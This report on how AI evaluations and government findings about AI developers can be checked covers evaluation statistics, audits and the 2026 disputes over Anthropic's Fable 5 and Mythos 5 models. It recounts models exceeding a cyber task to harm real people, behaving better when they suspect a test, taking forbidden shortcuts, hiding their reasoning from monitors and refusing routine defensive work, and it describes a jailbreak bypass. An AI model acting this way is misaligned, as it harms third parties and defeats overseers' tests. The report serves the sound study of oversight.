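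Scores from different evaluations may not be comparable over time if the test has changed. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, it used more questions about Communist Party narratives than it had for DeepSeek, and NIST warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI also compared its own scores with those in DeepSeek's technical report, so readers can examine both.

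The final step, inferring risk from test scores, is often the least explained, though it requires the most judgement. In response to the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The hijacking test supports a warning to companies that let the model act on their behalf with access to sensitive data, but it gives much less reason for concern to a company that uses the model to summarise public documents. An outsider can contest this step without access to the model, but only if the agency has written down its assumptions about who uses the model and for what.

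### How many runs are enough

Evaluators often want to show that something almost never happens. If a model fails in a proportion p of cases, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
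| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and evaluators would need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Even that rate may be too high, because if people gave the model a million such tasks a day, it would fail a thousand of them.

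Runs are often not independent. Running ten tasks ten times each gives 100 results, but if the model always fails at some tasks and never at others, those results are no more informative about new tasks than one run of each task, and the limit goes back to 26%. A report should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs. Attackers also do not pick requests at random, so three thousand clean runs on ordinary harmful requests put no limit on how often a carefully designed jailbreak would work.

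One of AISI's tests shows how uncertain small samples can be. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%. At that rate, a second laboratory that ran the test ten times would have about a one in ten chance of never seeing the behaviour.

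AISI itself reported the incident and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This was a sensible response, but it makes old and new scores harder to compare. A model may do worse in the new tests because it is weaker or because it has less access to the internet.

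### Models that recognise a test

Running an evaluation more times does not help if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

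Anthropic uses a narrower measure, looking for signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic has said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

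Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Fable 5.2, a related Anthropic model, to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

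Those figures can still illustrate the problem. Suppose that a model cheats in 34% of runs when it takes the work to be real and in 7% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of an agency's runs, the agency will measure

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

while customers, whose work really is real, could see a rate of up to 34%. A second laboratory using similar tests would also get about 8%. Replication would confirm the wrong answer.

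AISI and Anthropic ran into this problem after the July incident. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether the newer models had benefited from better training or had noticed they were being tested. The usual lack of access did not cause this dispute, since Anthropic had its own model and AISI had run the original evaluation. To resolve it, someone would have to vary how strongly the model suspects it is being tested while keeping everything else the same.

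Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

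Evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to find out what the models suspect, but this is becoming less useful. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when AISI tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has not published figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

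The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues more broadly that regulators are asking for assurances that nobody can yet verify. It argues that behavioural tests, used in place of that verification, provide "fragile assurance", which is informative but gets treated as more conclusive than it is. It recommends that regulators demand less certainty while researchers find out what they can verify by looking inside models.

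Its example for 2028 is a 72-hour audit in a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps a computation hidden even from the machine's owner. A developer would submit the resulting certificate to the EU. It would report three things:

- how well a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, distinguishes one kind of behaviour from another
- how much the model's behaviour changes when auditors disable the internal feature in question
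- a digital fingerprint of the enclave, so that others can confirm what ran

Outsiders could check such a certificate without seeing the model's weights, but they would still need a specialist to tell them whether a probe for deception had detected deception or only something that usually accompanies it.

### A careful finding with its evidence removed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to a developer in 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much faster the company was improving its models. They saw internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A government agency that tested a model on the same terms would have the same difficulty publishing its evidence.

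Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that progress on an index combining many benchmarks had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

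Readers can debate those figures, but they can't see a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

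Brinsa also gives an example of what access can reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of its report, it conceded that the overall effect might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report drew too much from a small staff survey.

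A wider right to publish does not always mean fewer redactions. In October, METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under an agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto it. Anthropic removed nothing. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on much more sensitive data. Evaluators with access to better evidence may be able to publish less of it.

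METR secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government agency could do both. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access to companies in future for criticising redactions. Tirole's theory would lead us to look for hidden inducements of this kind.

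Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued for more openness in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists must trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they should see enough to form their own view on the difficult judgements. This would also show which evaluators were good. The November assessment only partly meets that standard, because a reader can redo some of the benchmark analysis but must trust METR's account of how the private evidence shifted its conclusion.

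### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit of a developer should state how much confidence it can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they rely less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole.
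- **AAL-3** would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

They recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors might see a model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions. Only a few auditors would see the most sensitive items, and only on the company's premises. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of the second level, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, METR did not try out the unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

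Government agencies could label their findings in the same way. Readers could better judge a finding that a model's safeguards are weak if the agency added that it had used the public product for two weeks and seen none of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of them changes. That would stop officials from relying on a test of a version that no longer exists.

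One proposal is for a nonprofit to check the auditors, modelled on the US board that inspects company auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would oversee private auditors, so it would not check CAISI or AISI unless legislators extended its remit. If they did, the government's role would become a weakness, because officials would be approving the rules for judging their own work. The leak of the US board's inspection lists to KPMG suggests that the nonprofit would itself need to be inspected.

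Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well and are proposing oversight of their own field, but their employers could gain business from the scheme.

### How to check a test that stays secret

In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data it has kept to itself, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. This stops developers from training their models on the questions but also hides any bad ones from critics. A sealed test set could allow for some checking:

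1. Before the test, the agency publishes a cryptographic hash of the questions and scoring rules. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word of them.
2. The agency runs the test and publishes the scores.
3. A reviewer with a security clearance reads a random sample of the questions and rescores some of the answers.
4. When the agency retires the questions, it publishes them, and anyone can confirm that they match the code.

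The code proves that officials did not change the test after seeing a result they disliked, but the reviewer has to judge whether the test was good. The third step matters most if the questions concern nerve agents, because the agency may never be able to publish them.

The agency could also ask a second laboratory with cleared staff to repeat the test. It could look for one in the nine countries and the EU that already cooperate through the network described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST also lists a joint exercise by AISI and CAISI, but a joint exercise is not a back-check, because each team knows what the other is finding. The second laboratory should finish its work before it learns the first one's result.

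A second laboratory checking the result should also use some tools of its own. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 with agent software from Inspect, a toolkit that AISI developed and gives away. AISI released more of its software in June 2026. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but if the shared software fails to bring out an ability, both laboratories will miss it. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement will then be weaker evidence than it seems.

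The easiest way to make an evaluation checkable is to keep the logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth case from January. It could not have found this case if it had deleted the January transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

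An agency could keep the full record of every run, including failed attempts, and let a cleared reviewer read some of it later. The reviewer would not need the developer's permission to use the model again, and could read the record even after the model was retired. If a reviewer picks 300 runs at random and finds no scoring errors, the agency probably scored fewer than 1% of its runs wrongly. A reviewer cannot tell from the record what the model would have done with better elicitation, so one who suspects that the testers gave up too early still needs the model.

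## Disputes over United States government judgements of AI developers in 2026

The US government made two damaging judgements about Anthropic in 2026. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models after a report that one of them had a flaw in its safeguards. Anthropic fought the supply chain designation in court and negotiated an end to the restrictions on its models. In September a nonprofit sued to obtain the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release.

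### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The dispute over them was short:

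- 2 June: President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models.
- 9 June: Anthropic released both models.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.
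- 13 June: David Sacks, a presidential adviser, published the administration's side of the story.
- 26 June: The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 went back on sale.

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. After learning of the researchers' report, the government issued its order.

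Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the administration's "AI czar". He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the administration had then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the bypass. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. The next day a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

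Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read code and point out flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would also do. The company did not think a narrow jailbreak should force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users.

These accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Anthropic accepts that the bypass worked. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The two sides disagreed mainly about how serious the bypass was. Sacks thought that any bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon had to be serious, while Anthropic judged it by what an attacker would gain over tools that were already available. The Seattle food inspectors who watched the same cook make the same salad dressing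 had a similar disagreement about whether what they had all seen was a violation.

### What outsiders could confirm

Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. It reports that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. This comparison, which was missing from the 2023 scare about chatbots and pandemics, is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that was new.

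It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself. The Amazon researchers reported what they happened to get, and someone who spent a month with the same technique might have got more. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the report persuaded officials that jailbreaks reaching the model's more dangerous abilities would soon follow. Rerunning Amazon's examples on weaker models cannot show whether they were right. That would have required pushing the technique as far as possible on Fable 5 and comparing the results with what Mythos 5 could do.

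Several of the central claims still rest on one side's word:

| Claim | Who made it | Support from anyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic | Sacks described such a finding by an unnamed partner; Amazon would not confirm the details |
| Amodei refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | Politico reported only that he resisted withdrawing the model |
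| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | CyberScoop agreed that the abilities were not cutting-edge, but named no laboratory that had repeated the tests |
| The safeguards were extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing the view of CAISI's researchers | None from a body independent of both Anthropic and the Commerce Department |
| A China-linked group had got into Mythos | An anonymous source quoted by Semafor | None |

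The last claim, if true, would change what the dispute was about. Semafor's source said the White House had acted partly on this suspicion because it feared the group might copy the model's abilities. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks its products inside China. That answer does not directly deny that a group got in. Outsiders had gained access to a restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach.

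The terms of the order fit the suspicion that officials had secret intelligence fairly well. The order did not restrict Americans, though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. It also restricted Mythos 5, which had never gone on general sale, and a hole in Fable 5's safeguards does not by itself explain that. But the Commerce Department may have used export controls, which concern foreigners, simply because they were the quickest power it had. If officials did have secret intelligence, no test of the jailbreak could have shown whether the order was justified.

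### Was the technical question decided?

The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. This gap matters when an attacker can retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. Anthropic adds that anything that gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

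CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a threat to national security. Both views could be right, since generally strong safeguards may still have one serious gap. To find out whether these did, a reader would need CAISI's logs, or at least a statement of how long its testers spent and what they looked for.

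Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials, particularly on access by foreign nationals. A better classifier would not identify which users are foreign, since it applies to everyone.

Anthropic also made four commitments along with the fix:

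- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry

The outcome looks much more like a settlement than a ruling, because nobody had to decide whether the technique had been dangerous once the classifier blocked it. As a result, a government official facing the next jailbreak has no precedent to follow.

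Anthropic had good reasons to settle. Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that an open fight with the administration could have hindered the sale. A lawsuit would also have been difficult. The usual statute for such controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so Anthropic would probably have had to rely on the Constitution.

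The settlement had drawbacks for people who took no part in it. Anthropic expects the new classifier to block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CyberScoop reported that security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, these users are being inconvenienced by a fix they did not need.

It is hard to tell whether the order was a pretext. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, though Sacks insisted the two were unconnected. The order covered only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic presented evidence that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. But Axios reported that OpenAI had limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble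 and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best".

Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, made a similar complaint about "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the office that had stopped Fable 5 also let companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. This makes it harder to see what standard the office was applying, though it doesn't show that the June order was wrong.

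### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic accepts that nobody has an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is, which leaves developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to step in. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it has begun drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
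2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The June dispute would have centred on the first criterion, which outsiders could check. A laboratory with Amazon's report could run the same requests on GPT-5.5 in an afternoon. The fourth criterion is much harder to measure because it requires guessing what strangers will think of.

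Anthropic's proposal does not yet include a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule could decide a case. Suppose an official scores the Amazon bypass from 0 to 3 on each criterion. It gets 0 for capability gain, because weaker models can do the same, 1 for breadth, and 3 for each of the other two, because the technique was simple. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying makes more sense here, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use.

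But capability gain is also the criterion that developers could most easily use to their advantage. It compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, including rival models with poor safeguards. If every leading developer's safeguards fail in the same way, each can point to the others and score its own jailbreak near zero. The score would also fall as weaker models improve, even if the number of successful attacks went up. A government using the scale would also need a fixed baseline, such as what a skilled attacker could do without AI.

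The companies drafting the scale either sell the models it would be applied to or host them for others. They know the subject better than anyone else, and Amazon's part in the June dispute suggests that they will sometimes report each other. But a scale can only rank jailbreaks, so someone with public authority still has to decide what score justifies taking a product away from its users.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

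The earlier dispute began over a contract with Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to lift those bans too.

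On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed two formal determinations on 3 March, each under a separate statute. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive one of them until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

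Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so two courts examined much the same evidence. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. A federal district court in San Francisco set aside the label under the older law on 27 August. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the newer law by two votes to one.

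The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcement. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, perhaps through a hidden backdoor. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust the company, partly because it had criticised them in the press.

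The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the exclusion. The two courts read the same facts very differently:

| Evidence | District court | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Department has it | It trains each new version, and the Department will need new versions |
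| Past refusals | A health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once |
| An executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation | Amodei had told the Department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection | The episode left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed |
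| Milder measures | Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered any | A "clean break" avoided a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude |
| Motive | Officials wanted to make an example of a critic | Anthropic had refused a contract term that the Department thought essential |

The ruling depended largely on how the majority read the statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, the company's own description of how it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks provided most of the evidence the government needed. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the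 narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was neither deceptive nor subversive. She worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

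Henderson's argument about risk is stronger than the majority's. A saboteur is dangerous because the victim does not know what is coming, whereas Anthropic had told the Department which two uses it would not allow, so the Department could plan around them or buy from someone else. The majority's best point is that neither side could be sure in advance what a future Claude would refuse near the boundary of those uses. That uncertainty is a real problem for an army, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed the Department was free to do, than to find that the company was a security risk.

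### Evidence that neither court had

Neither court tested Claude, and the government's case did not depend on test results, although the Department could have obtained them. According to the California court, the Department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. If officials feared that the next version would refuse lawful orders, they could have given it a few thousand realistic tasks and counted the refusals. The record contained no explanation of why this would have been insufficient.

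The government's lawyers told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They are partly right, because a developer could make a model behave perfectly until a hidden trigger came up. But the government conceded that this is equally true of every other developer's models, so opacity is a reason for caution about all of them and can't show that Anthropic's are worse.

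The California court was better able to assess motive, because it could compare the memo with officials' conduct at the time. Michael's memo of 2 March described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs, to force Anthropic to supply Claude. In April several agencies began working with the company on its first Mythos model. The court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech.

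The D.C. Circuit rejected the same claim because it thought the refused contract term explained the exclusion well enough. Both explanations could be partly true. The contract dispute explains why the Department stopped buying from Anthropic, but it does not explain well why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Only the California case involved that wider ban.

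The courts also differed over procedure. The California court held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, much as the D.C. Circuit had required for Ralls and its wind farms in 2014. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit allowed the Department to hear the company afterwards because the Department had claimed urgency. It added that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since put its case to the Secretary and lost. This reasoning is worrying for anyone who relies on process review, because the official who reconsidered the decision had already publicly called it "final". His second refusal is therefore weak evidence of what an earlier hearing might have achieved.

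The record could also have contained much less. The older statute bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this clause. If a court reads it broadly, officials could avoid review of a weak finding by keeping their reasons secret.

### Where the litigation stands

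The court in California quicklyblocked the first label, provisionally, on 26 March. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. While both cases were pending, Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

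On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also faults the majority, for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described narrower threats.

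The D.C. Circuit had not announced by 20 November whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, but three cases are few, and courts refuse most requests of this kind. In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, one label is void and the other is in force, although both rest on nearly the same facts.

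### The unpublished review framework

The White House says it finalised a voluntary framework on 1 August for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The framework applies to closed models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the Protect Democracy Project used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority behind the framework. On 1 September the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, and sought a preliminary injunction.

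Allen, writing for the organisation that brought the suit, says the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products. This is too strong if Executive Order 14409 is taken at face value, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. But in June, ten days after the order set up a voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that knows this may feel unable to decline a voluntary review.

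If Protect Democracy wins, the public would be able to read some of the records, though perhaps with large gaps, because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material and confidential business information. The court would decide only which pages the government must release, not whether the framework sets a sensible threshold or whether officials apply it fairly.

The June dispute shows why publishing the framework would still be useful. If the framework sets a threshold for how dangerous a jailbreak must be before officials act, a developer can argue that its own case falls below it, and an outside critic can argue that the threshold is too lenient. It would also be useful to know if there is no threshold. There is a fair case for withholding the test questions, but hiding the names of participating companies or the legal basis of the scheme is much harder to justify, because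 publishing them would not help anyone cheat on a test.

### The five questions in 2026

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Supply-chain label | Review framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was claimed, and by what standard? | A bypass made the models a security risk; no agreed standard | Anthropic might make Claude fail when needed; two legal definitions | No finding about one model, but the standard for future findings |
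| What record was there? | Amazon's report and CAISI's tests | A short memo, emails and later sworn statements | The framework itself |
| Who else could see it? | Anthropic and Amazon | Anthropic, in part only after it sued; then the courts | Outsiders cannot |
| Who could redo the work or rule on it? | Anthropic reran the examples; CAISI tested the safeguards | Two courts, which did not test Claude | A court can order disclosure but not judge the contents |
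| Could this change the outcome in time? | Yes, after 18 days, by agreement | Partly: provisional relief in weeks from one court, none from the other | Not for models that officials reviewed before disclosure |

Nobody in any of the three disputes had both the technical skill to settle it and independence from the parties. In the June dispute, the people with the skill all worked for Anthropic, for Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, or for the department that had issued the order. The judges in the supply-chain cases were independent of both sides, but they were deciding a legal question and had no test results to examine.

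This would have been fairly easy to put right for Fable 5. A neutral laboratory with Amazon's report could have rerun the examples on several public models within a day, then spent a week trying to get further results from Fable 5 with the same technique. It would have had an answer well before the 18 days were up. These tests would not have settled whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That question depends on access logs and intelligence, and a reviewer would have needed a security clearance to investigate it.

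## Laws and proposals for auditing or appealing an AI regulator's findings

Most of the laws and proposals of 2026 aim to help governments oversee developers better, but some also specify how a developer, or anyone else, could check the government. They differ in who makes the finding, who can test it, who rules on a challenge, and whether people can keep using the model while the challenge is pending.

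### The European procedure

The most complete procedure already in force is the European Commission's, for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Commission added the procedural details in July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A case could go through these steps:

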